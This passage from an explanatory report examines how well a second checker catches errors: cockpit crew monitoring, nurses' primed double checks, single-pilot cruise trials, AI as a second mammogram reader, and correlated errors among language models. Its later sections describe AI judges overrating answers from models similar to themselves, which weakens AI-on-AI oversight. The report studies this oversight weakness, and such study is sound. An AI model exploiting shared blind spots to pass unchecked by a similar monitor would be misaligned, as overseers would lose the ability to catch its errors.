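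Catch rates also depend on what counts as caught. An observer who sees no reaction can't always tell whether the pilot missed the error or decided to ignore it. In the 1999 report, 54% of the errors were intentional departures from procedure. The pilot who makes one already knows about it, and the other pilot may do the same thing, so a catch rate that includes these errors partly measures how much the two pilots agree with the procedures. Such departures are still a bad sign, because according to Flight Safety Foundation, crews that made more of them also mishandled more of their other errors, although they faced about the same number of outside difficulties.

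Most uncaught errors did no visible harm. In the archive, about a quarter of all errors led to another error or left the aircraft in a state that reduced safety margins. When Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences on 31 of their flights, 89% of the deviations had no discernible effect, usually because another safeguard worked. For example, if the crew forgot the thousand-foot call, the autopilot still leveled the aircraft at the correct altitude.

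Pilots on their first flight together made 22.4 deviations per flight, compared with 14.2 for pilots who had flown together before. There were only eight such first flights, and the difference was on the edge of what chance could produce. The checking experiments might lead us to expect the opposite, but they measured how carefully people check a partner with a good record, whereas this comparison counted errors made. As a crew becomes familiar, its members could make fewer errors while also checking each other less carefully.

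### What accidents say about monitoring

The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which crew error had played a part. It found inadequate monitoring or challenging (telling the other pilot about a mistake) in 31 of them (84%). According to Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, the board identified 70 such failures, and in 53 of them the crew had failed to catch an error that the board considered a cause of the accident.

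This percentage can't measure how badly pilots monitor each other, because accident investigators see only the errors that got past the checks. Calculating a rate would also require counting the errors that colleagues caught. Suppose pilots at each of two airlines make 10,000 serious errors, and colleagues catch 99% of them at the first airline and half at the second. If one uncaught error in a hundred ends in an accident, the first airline has one accident and the second has 50, but every accident report at both airlines will describe a failure to catch an error.

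To learn whether bad monitoring distinguishes accident flights from others, we also need to know how common it is on flights that land safely. Berman, using a strict standard, saw at least one monitoring deviation on each of his 60 flights. An investigator applying that standard would find inadequate monitoring in every accident and on every uneventful flight. The board surely set a higher bar for calling monitoring inadequate, but it had no count of ordinary flights judged by the same standard. The accident files do show that failed monitoring can contribute to deaths, and they show which errors it failed to stop.

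NASA collects voluntary reports from pilots about incidents that fell short of an accident. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, by Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, analyzed 200 of these reports from 1992 to 1996, all chosen because the crew had failed to monitor something. In 187 of them, the pilot explained how the mistake was discovered. The crew noticed it in 100 reports, air traffic control in 84, and an onboard alert caught it in 23 (some reports named more than one). The researchers had expected alerts to catch the most mistakes. Where the reports gave figures, the aircraft had on average strayed 1,100 feet from its assigned altitude or flown 11 miles before anyone noticed.

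Controllers thus helped detect 45% of these mistakes, but they made only 11% of the catches on Berman's flights. The difference probably comes from how mistakes get into each sample. Nobody files a report when a colleague corrects a wrong altitude within two seconds, or when the mistake is never noticed. The reports are therefore mostly about mistakes that had grown large enough to see on a controller's radar. Sumwalt and Morrison's team warns that the reports don't show how common such errors are overall.

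The reports are more useful for learning what the crews were doing at the time. Three quarters of the lapses began while the aircraft was climbing, descending or about to descend. Many crews were busy with the radio, paperwork or the flight computer, but in 40% of the reports the crew mentioned at most one other task, so attention can fail on a quiet flight too.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The patient gets two checks only if the second is independent, meaning that the second nurse works out the drug and dose from the prescription herself before comparing her answer with her colleague's. In a primed check, the first nurse tells her the answer and asks her to agree.

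Say a child weighing 12 kilograms should get 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram. That is 180 milligrams, or 7.5 milliliters of a syrup containing 24 milligrams per milliliter. The first nurse miscalculates and draws up 10 milliliters. If she holds out the syringe and says "ten milliliters, all right?", the second nurse can confirm the volume without checking the arithmetic, much as the nurse and pharmacist in the chemotherapy case checked that the order was properly completed.

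*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) is an observational study of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know which kind of check was used later compared the observers' notes with the medical records to find errors. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always complied in some form. But 3,296 of those doses (92.5%) got a primed check, and only 36 (1%) got an independent one. The other 231 had an incomplete double check or none.

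Where the rules required double checking, the study found no clear difference in errors between doses that were double-checked and doses that weren't. The odds of an error were 11% lower for double-checked doses, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. For the other 1,577 doses, the second check was optional, and nurses double-checked about a quarter of them. The doses they checked had 29% lower odds of an error than the ones they didn't, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

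An optional check might seem to help when a compulsory one doesn't because the nurse who asks for it is worried about a particular dose, and her colleague then looks carefully. Or nurses may ask for checks when the ward is quiet and they would have made fewer mistakes anyway. The two results may not differ at all, since their ranges of uncertainty overlap a good deal. Nurses chose which doses to check, so the study can show only an association, and 36 independent checks are far too few to tell whether independent checking works.

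Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, including Westbrook, reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and rated three of them as good. One of the three linked double checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. Few of the 13 separated independent from primed checks. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether two nurses make fewer errors than one. If most of the double checks in those studies were primed, as on Westbrook's wards, the studies tested a much weaker safeguard than the one hospitals think they have.

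The laboratory experiments drew the same distinction by showing or hiding the first result. Seeing it did much harm in one task and little in another. Nurses may be closer to the harmful case, because they have other patients waiting and can see that the first nurse is competent. A hospital could test this guess by randomly assigning wards to one kind of check or the other, as long as someone made sure the independent checks stayed independent.

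### Bridge, cockpit and ward

These rates, even the 35% for primary deviations, are far from Seifert and Hutchins's judgment that navigation teams correct virtually all of their errors. Part of the gap comes from what was counted, since Seifert and Hutchins had no list of every small departure from the manual. The cockpit rate would probably be a good deal higher if we counted only errors that threatened the aircraft, but nobody has published that figure for Berman's flights.

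Knowledge explains the least of the difference among the four conditions for detection, which are access, knowledge, attention and perspective. The two pilots know each other's jobs almost completely, and so do two nurses on the same ward. If that were enough, the cockpit should catch errors more often than the bridge, where a plotter shares only part of an observer's work.

Navigators can see one another's errors more easily than pilots or nurses can. A bad bearing shows up on the chart within moments, but a wrongly set switch may have no visible effect for an hour, and a nurse who sees a syringe doesn't see the calculation behind the dose. The cockpit counts are consistent with the ship studies, since pilots were best at catching errors that left something visible and worst at noticing that nobody had made a plan.

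The settings also differ in whether the person checking has a separate perspective. A ship's plotter uses the observer's number in his own work, so a mistake gets in his way. Two pilots reading the same panel, or two nurses reading the same label, look at the same thing with the same expectation. The air traffic controller is the exception in aviation, because he has his own display and his own reason to care where the aircraft is. He is more like the ship's plotter than the second pilot is, even though he may be unable to fly.

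In both cockpits and ships, help also seems to flow mainly from the senior person to the junior one. On the ship, the senior members had done the junior jobs and the reverse was rarely true, so either knowledge or rank could explain the pattern. First officers know how to fly, yet they caught captains' deviations at less than half the rate at which captains caught theirs. Teaching juniors more about the senior job may therefore do little unless they also feel able to speak up. It would help to know how much more often junior sailors halt work on a carrier's flight deck than first officers tell captains to break off a landing.

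## Trials that take away one of two human checkers

A first officer who hesitates to correct a captain may still make a flight safer. Measuring how much a second person helps requires removing that person, and people have tried this in aviation and breast screening, where a machine seemed able to do part of the work. Aircraft manufacturers want one pilot to fly an airliner alone during the cruise phase of long flights. Breast screening programs in much of Europe have two radiologists read every X-ray, and some have let software replace one of them or decide which X-rays need both. The main test with pilots involved 18 people in a simulator, while the screening studies cover several hundred thousand women.

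### The argument over one pilot in cruise

European rules require two pilots on large airliners, and the longest flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers propose extended minimum crew operations, in which these flights would carry only two pilots. Both would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing, but in cruise one would sleep while the other flew alone, for up to two and a half hours at a time. A more distant idea, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot on the aircraft.

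Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to look into single-pilot flying in 2017, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Supporters point out that little happens in cruise and that airlines are short of pilots and would save on salaries and training. They also see it as the next step in a long trend, since airliners in the 1950s carried a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator as well as two pilots. In 2022 Airbus said it wanted an aircraft that could manage a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, lighten the workload, give more help with system failures and reduce the risk of error. But Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) note in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* that the manufacturers have not explained how they will achieve this.

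Pilots' associations oppose the plan. In its 2021 position paper *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, the European Cockpit Association argues that people make mistakes but also notice and correct each other's, and that this safety net would disappear. It also asks why manufacturers, if their new technology is as good as they claim, don't add it to two-pilot cockpits to make flying even safer. The association worries about training too, because first officers learn to command by flying beside captains.

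Manufacturers want to sell aircraft and pilots want to protect their jobs, but the two sides also use different standards. EASA asks whether one pilot with better equipment would be as safe as two pilots are today, whereas the pilots compare one pilot with better equipment to two pilots with that same better equipment. The new cockpit could meet the first standard and fail the second, in which case the disagreement would be about who should benefit from the improvement.

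### Nine crews over the Atlantic

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes a study that EASA commissioned from Dutch and German aerospace research centers. In September 2024 they tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain always played the resting pilot, while the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. When that pilot called for help, the captain returned to his seat within a few minutes, but he could not touch the controls or join in any decision until 15 minutes after the call. The rule allowed for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

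Each crew flew two scenarios. In the first, the aircraft was passing Portugal on its way to Buenos Aires when the cabin crew reported that a passenger felt dizzy. He lost consciousness, recovered, and then became critically ill, and a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Meanwhile Lisbon, the obvious airport, closed because of strong crosswinds. In the second, one hydraulic system overheated over the North Atlantic, and another began losing fluid as soon as the captain sat down. As a result, the aircraft needed a much longer runway, and the crew had to choose between continuing toward Iceland and turning back to Britain or Ireland.

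Most pilots found flying alone easy in the first scenario, with the sick passenger, and hard in the second, with the hydraulic failures. The median ratings for mental demand were 3.0 and 7.9, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings for the hydraulic failures ranged from 0 to 10, with two pilots at each extreme. Returning captains typically rated their own awareness of the situation higher than the pilots who had been there all along rated theirs. These self-ratings are weak evidence of who knew more, because people who have missed a fact don't know to lower their rating.

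The crews' choices of airport are more informative. In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose a new airport without waiting for the captain to return and complete the recovery period, and in four of those the crew later changed the choice. (The report's sections count this differently. Only six choices were made before the captain was back in the cockpit, and the crews changed two of them.) The first choice wasn't necessarily a mistake. One crew, for example, switched to an airport with a longer runway and better weather.

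One choice was clearly a mistake. A pilot flying alone overlooked the closure of Lisbon airport and headed there. He discovered the error later, while explaining his decision to the captain and going through the options with him, and they diverted to Faro. The captain seems to have prompted him to recheck his own reasoning without telling him the answer. Elsewhere, the report says the captain had himself asked for a course to the closed airport, so he may at first have accepted the error along with the plan. In a different crew, the captain was already back when he chose Lisbon, and he too had missed the notice of the closure, so both pilots can overlook the same notice even when both are awake.

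Another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure. The aircraft sounded an alert, and he switched it back on at once. The alert did the second pilot's job well here because the aircraft can detect whether the autopilot is on, but no cockpit system detected that Lisbon was a bad choice.

Three crews also calculated their landing distance without the thrust reversers, which help an aircraft brake and still worked after the failure. They got more than 3,400 meters, which ruled out the nearby airports and left London, about an hour further away, as the remaining option. Rutten and colleagues couldn't tell whether these crews were being cautious or had forgotten to select the reversers. If they forgot, this is another error that two pilots working together can miss.

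Every run left one pilot alone for a period, so the trials can't show how many of the errors a crew with both pilots present throughout would have made or caught. The captains spent their rest awake in a briefing room or at a coffee bar, and everyone knew the captain's rest would be interrupted. Rutten and colleagues make no statistical claims from nine crews and present the trials as a way to find problems, not to measure them.

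### Asleep, ill or simply absent

Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (June 2025) that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their three main reasons were the difficulty of detecting that a pilot is incapacitated, the loss of cross-checking, and sleep inertia. Only the loss of cross-checking concerns one person catching another's errors, and the evidence for it is quite different from the evidence for the other two.

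The evidence on incapacitation is the strongest. In the companion report on single-pilot flying, Rutten and colleagues cite US accident data from 1980 to 1989. Charter flights and similar services had 32 cases of incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter aircraft differ from airliners in other ways, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap this large. The second pilot helps here mainly by being awake and able to fly, which has little to do with noticing errors.

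When one pilot is asleep in a bunk, somebody or something has to notice if the other collapses. In an older simulator study, a colleague took a minute and a half on average to notice a subtle incapacitation. Cameras and eye trackers can't yet do as well. Checking whether the pilot is still pressing buttons doesn't help much in cruise, when the pilot may not need to press any for a long time. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that is too slow, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

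Fatigue makes this worse. In a separate experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. This also happens on ordinary flights. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8% of 7,200 pilots who answered a survey in August and September 2026 had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. Even if the true figure is half as high, manufacturers can argue that a proper sleep in a bunk would help, and pilots can argue that somebody who dozes off alone has no colleague to wake him.

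Sleep inertia determines how quickly the second pilot becomes useful again, and the final report says it can last up to 35 minutes. At 35,000 feet, a pilot who loses cabin pressure has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask in that time. A waiting period after waking is difficult to enforce. In the Munich trials, five of the nine captains in the first scenario and six in the second started helping before their 15 minutes were up, and several pilots called the rule artificial. The captains' early help did no harm because they had not really been asleep, but a captain who had been might be just as keen to help and perform much worse.

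For cross-checking, the final report relies mostly on reasoning. It goes through 25 situations, such as a fuel leak or bad weather on the route, and concludes that in ten of them an aircraft system or a procedure must take over the second pilot's check to keep safety the same. Rutten and colleagues had found no such system or procedure. They expect software could check predictable tasks but not every decision. This leaves the lone pilot checking his own work, and whatever led him to make a mistake may also lead him to approve it.

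This shows that something would be lost, but not how much. The final report cites only one error of judgment from the Munich trials, the choice of Lisbon. Almost all the participants said that they missed having someone to check them, but pilots can't easily judge how many errors a colleague saves them from. In observations of ordinary flights, the second pilot corrected only about one in nine of the deviations that an observer recorded, which suggests that the loss may be smaller than the word "cornerstone" in the final report implies. But most of those deviations were trivial, and nobody has counted how often a second pilot improves a decision about where to land.

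EASA also already accepts some loss of cross-checking. Its current guidance lets one pilot take a controlled rest in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies alone. The manufacturers' proposal extends this to about two and a half hours and moves the sleeping pilot out of the cockpit. The move makes the sleeping pilot much harder to reach if the other is incapacitated, but it affects cross-checking less, because a sleeping pilot checks nothing in either place.

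None of this proves that flying with one pilot awake is less safe, but the manufacturers had to show that it was as safe, and they gave the researchers no details of the systems meant to make it so. Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency now foresees a "smart cockpit" that would monitor the crew's alertness and reduce its workload, but that manufacturers would first have to prove the benefit of the new technology on normal flights with two pilots. This partly agrees with the pilots' argument, because any improvement would reach cockpits with two pilots first.

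### Why software might make a good second reader

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. If either of the two radiologists who read it sees something suspicious, they or a panel usually discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. An interval cancer is one found after a clear result and before the next screening. Some interval cancers grew after the X-ray, but others were already there and everybody missed them, so the number of interval cancers is a rough guide to how many errors got past every checker. Cockpits and hospital wards have no such guide.

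Two radiologists have similar training, and both expect nearly every image to be normal. A program may learn from a very large number of images, including ones whose diagnosis a biopsy later settled, and can pick up patterns that radiologists don't use. It also doesn't tire during a shift. For these reasons, it could miss different cancers from the ones a radiologist misses. But it works from the same image, so a tumor hidden by dense tissue is hidden from both, and a radiologist who sees the program's answer first may repeat it.

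Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, avoided this second problem by hiding the program's conclusions from the radiologists until a panel discussed the flagged cases. In their study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and the program each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a hospital in Stockholm, and the panel discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found in the same women.

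The two radiologists and the program together found 269 cancers. The two radiologists found 250 of them, one radiologist and the program found 261, and the program alone found 246. One radiologist and the program would have recalled about 4% fewer women than two radiologists.

These totals show that the program flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed (269 − 250), and the radiologists flagged 23 that the program missed (269 − 246). The program and at least one radiologist found the other 227, so the radiologists caught 92% of the cancers that the program caught. If their misses had been independent of the program's, they would also have caught 92% of all the cancers present, which gives a total of about 271. The program and both radiologists would then have missed only about two cancers.

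Two is almost certainly far too few. In another Swedish trial, women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists had 1.76 interval cancers per thousand, and at that rate the women in Stockholm would have had nearly a hundred. Many of those would have been absent or too small to see at screening, but it is hard to believe that only two were visible. More likely, some cancers are very hard for both radiologists and software to detect. The program found enough different cancers to be a useful second reader, but its misses were not independent of the radiologists' misses.

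ScreenTrustCAD also can't show how carefully a radiologist would read with a program as the only partner. Every radiologist in the study still had a human colleague reading the same images, so none had a new reason to read more or less carefully. The result for one radiologist and the program was calculated from their separate readings. Testing whether radiologists would read as carefully in that arrangement would require a trial in which they work that way.

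### Sorting the mammograms

In the other two large studies, radiologists could see the program's results while they read the mammograms. MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden, assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could see the score, and on the more suspicious images the program also marked the places that had raised it. AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%.

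Screening with AI support found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, and double reading found 262 among 52,872. With AI support, most images had only one human reader, who might miss cancers that a colleague would have caught. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in the trial's final paper, in *The Lancet*, that there were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, or 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand women. The ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its goal, because the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

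Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer came to light before the next round, so the extra cancers can't all have been ones that would soon have caused symptoms. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have done any harm. Finding cancers earlier may still help, but the new arrangement corrected fewer than 76 dangerous errors.

The PRAIM study is larger and less tightly controlled. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women screened at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. They could choose whether to use the program, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used it. The program labeled more than half of the images as normal. It also had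 a feature its developers called a safety net, which alerted radiologists to look again when they judged an image unsuspicious but the program rated it highly suspicious.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand women in the AI group, with slightly fewer recalls, and 5.7 in the other group. The safety net led radiologists to 204 of the cancers in the AI group, about one in eight. We can't tell how many of the 204 the other radiologist would have caught anyway. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, but radiologists chose which images to use the program for, and may have done so for reasons that no adjustment captures.

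| Study | What the program did | Cancers found with AI and without | Recalls with AI and without | Interval cancers with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, 55,581 women | Replaced one of two readers, in a calculation | 261 and 250 | About 4% fewer with AI | Not reported |
| MASAI, about 106,000 women | Decided who got a second reader, and marked images | 6.4 and 5.0 per thousand | 2.1% and 1.9% | 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand |
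| PRAIM, 463,094 women | Labeled normal images and alerted readers | 6.7 and 5.7 per thousand | 3.7% and 3.8% | Not reported |

Of the three studies in the table, MASAI is the only one that randomly assigned women to a type of screening and the only one that shows what happened to them when most readings had no second radiologist. PRAIM added a program to two radiologists, which is the arrangement the pilots' associations want in the cockpit.

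### Radiologists who follow the program

Good overall results don't show that the radiologists kept their own judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether 27 radiologists would do so when given wrong advice. Each rated mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image is, while the screen showed a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system but was written by the researchers. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 images, 12 came with a wrong suggestion.

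The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of images when the suggestion was right and for about 20% when it was wrong. For the moderately experienced, the figures were 81% and 25%. The very experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

These radiologists could read mammograms well, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the drop. Wrong suggestions had a similar effect to the wrong instructions in Skitka's cockpit simulation. Experience helped, perhaps because experienced readers form an opinion before looking at the suggestion, or trust that opinion more.

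The drop overstates the danger in a real screening program. Nearly a third of the test suggestions were wrong, and ScreenTrustCAD's AI could not have performed as it did if it had been wrong that often. Choosing a neighboring category on the scale also doesn't always change what happens to the woman. But the experiment shows that a radiologist and a visible suggestion are not two independent readers, because a wrong suggestion makes the image harder for the radiologist to read correctly than it already was.

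It therefore matters whether radiologists see the program's output before or after they judge the images. PRAIM's safety net alerted radiologists only after they had reached a verdict, so it could correct a miss without causing one. The "normal" label is riskier, because a radiologist who sees it first may look less carefully at images where the program has missed something. In MASAI, radiologists saw the program's score and marks during the reading. The trial's interval cancers suggest that any harm from this was smaller than the benefit of the program, or at least not much larger, but the trial can't separate the two. Radiologists might have found more cancers if they had recorded their own opinion first.

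### Diagnoses that nobody shared

The best evidence on how much independence between people and AI might help comes from general medical diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 2,133 written case descriptions and more than 40,000 physicians' diagnoses of them. They gave the same cases to five language models and combined the physicians' and models' answers by a fixed rule. Neither the physicians nor the models saw the other group's answers.

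Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than groups of physicians alone or models alone, partly because physicians often had the right diagnosis when a model had the wrong one, and vice versa. As a result, adding a single model to a group of physicians helped, as did adding a single physician to a group of models. Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts this benefit when checkers find different cases difficult.

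Physicians' and models' diagnoses are easier to combine on written cases than on a ward. The facts in a written case have already been chosen, so neither a physician nor a model can go wrong by failing to ask a question or examine the patient, and those might be mistakes that they share. More accurate models have also appeared since, and they could make fewer mistakes that physicians would catch, in which case physicians would add less than they did here. Finally, the answers were combined by a rule, whereas a physician who reads a model's diagnosis before making one may tend to agree with a confident partner and lose much of the benefit, as the radiologists did.

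### What the machine took over

In both airliners and breast screening, a machine is meant to make up for the loss of one of two people, but the machines do different jobs. An autopilot keeps the aircraft on its course and altitude but doesn't assess whether the course makes sense, so when the second pilot leaves, nobody is left to disagree with the first. A screening program assesses every image for cancer, as the radiologist does, and sometimes reaches a different result, so it takes over the second reader's judgment as well as some of the work.

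The pilots who flew alone in Munich had nobody to rely on, and there was no sign that they became careless. Some read their checklists aloud, as if a colleague were listening. However, an oversight could last until the captain came back. A radiologist working with a program may rely on it and repeat its errors, which can then look like agreement between two readers.

Breast screening had another advantage, because a program can read hundreds of thousands of images without affecting patients' care, and biopsies and later diagnoses show who was right. In aviation, several pilots in the Munich trials asked for a system that recommends a diversion airport by comparing weather, runway length and the state of the aircraft. Airlines could run such a system silently on flights with two pilots, as the Stockholm hospital did with its program, and record when it would have disagreed with the crew and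 which choice was right. This would fit EASA's demand for evidence from normal operations, but it would take a long time because crews seldom need to divert. There would also be no equivalent of a biopsy to show whether an airport the crew rejected would have been the better choice.

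## How often language models make the same errors

Physicians and language models work well together on written cases partly because they tend to be wrong about different patients. Two language models that check each other may have less of this advantage, because developers train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text.

The team is worst off when both models give the same wrong answer, because their agreement looks like confirmation, whereas two different answers would alert anyone who compared them. Suppose two models each get a fifth of a set of four-option questions wrong, and a person reviews every question on which the models disagree. If the models' errors are independent and they choose among the wrong options at random, 1.3% of the questions will have an error that nobody reviews. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and they choose the same wrong option 60%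 of the time when both are wrong, 7.2% will.

### Choosing the same wrong option

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the data for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* from two public leaderboards, websites that score many models on the same test. The company Hugging Face's leaderboard provided 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm leaderboard provided answers from 71 models, including commercial ones, to 14,042 questions with four options. The questions cover dozens of academic and professional subjects, such as economics, history and law.

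When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random.

Some pairs of models almost always chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Two of Meta's models, one based on the other, did so on 97% of the questions that both missed. For Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, and they both missed about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links these two models. A manager who bought both to build a mixed-model team would have had nearly a clone team.

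When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm after adjusting for accuracy. Sharing a base architecture (the underlying design) added 8 points on Hugging Face. Helm includes many commercial models whose architecture is secret. More accurate models also agreed more. On Helm, two models from different developers agreed on about 60% of the questions both got wrong if they had average accuracy, and about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate, which is better than roughly five in six models. On Hugging Face, the rise was smaller, from 40% to 45%.

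The effect of accuracy is hard to interpret because some wrong options are more plausible than others. A weak model may choose almost at random, while a strong one rules out the implausible options and errs only when a wrong option is nearly right. Two strong models could then choose the same wrong answer more often without having more in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for this by using the wrong answers of all the other models to estimate how strongly each question draws models to one option.

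Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared the scores with their own ratings of 450 of the pairs. The errors of two models from different developers typically had a correlation of about 0.65. In a simulation, each employer used one of these models, picked at random, and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were surely unsuited to the job, but when one model wrongly rejected an applicant, another was unlikely to correct the mistake.

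### Allowing for accuracy

Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this with a measure they call CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

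If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on questions with k options, chance agreement is the probability that both are right plus the probability that both choose the same wrong option:

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance (0.64 + 0.04/3). If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. Similarity is one if the models always agree, zero if they agree only as often as independent models would, and negative if they agree less often than that.

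An older measure, error consistency, also adjusts for the models' accuracy, but it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA doesn't, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model is 51% sure of an answer and another is 49% sure of it, they can choose different answers even though they hardly disagree.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar errors. This supports Kim and colleagues' result, but the two groups used the same leaderboard and some of the same questions, so the two results aren't independent.

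Similarity also affects how well one model judges another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models, working without an answer key, mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the accuracy of the model being marked. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

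Kim and colleagues found that language models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. This is likely because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

### Hard questions or similar models

Neither measure accounts for some questions being harder than others, though Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty alone make checkers fail together. Suppose two models share no training and make their errors independently, but both find the same third of the questions hard. They answer the easy questions correctly and miss 60% of the hard ones, choosing at random among the wrong options when they miss. Each is then right 80% of the time, and they agree on 76% of the questions. This gives them a similarity of 0.31, the same as in the example above.

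Goel and colleagues thought difficulty was a minor factor because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this more directly in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* and reached a different result. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, then checked whether models still agreed more than these estimates predict. On both leaderboards, most of the excess agreement shrank a great deal, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. (Garg also worked on the paper by Kim and colleagues.)

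This result is inconclusive because the method treats any question the sampled models get wrong as difficult. If every model has learned the same falsehood, the question that tests it looks very hard, and the result doesn't show the shared error. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, those models hardly seemed similar, but they did once the sample included other developers' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that if questions can differ in enough hidden ways, any pattern of shared errors can be explained as independent errors on questions of different difficulty.

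On Hugging Face, a more flexible version of the method sorted the models into two clusters. The clusters corresponded more closely to the models' developers than to the subjects the models were good at, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity among these models is real. For Helm, they can't tell whether the models are independent or so alike that the method can't detect their similarity.

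The number of errors that get past a pair of models unnoticed depends only on how often both give the same wrong answer, but the remedy depends on why they do. If a question is hard for anybody, the team needs more information about the case, and a different checker may not help much. If the models have all learned the same falsehood, a person who learned the subject elsewhere may notice it at once.

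### Misreading a teammate in a card game

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* measures shared errors in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where the number of people or models who could have got a play right matters directly. Players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. They try to play the cards in the right order, and can help each other only with hints about the color or number of certain cards. The team loses a life when someone plays a wrong card, and a perfect score is 25.

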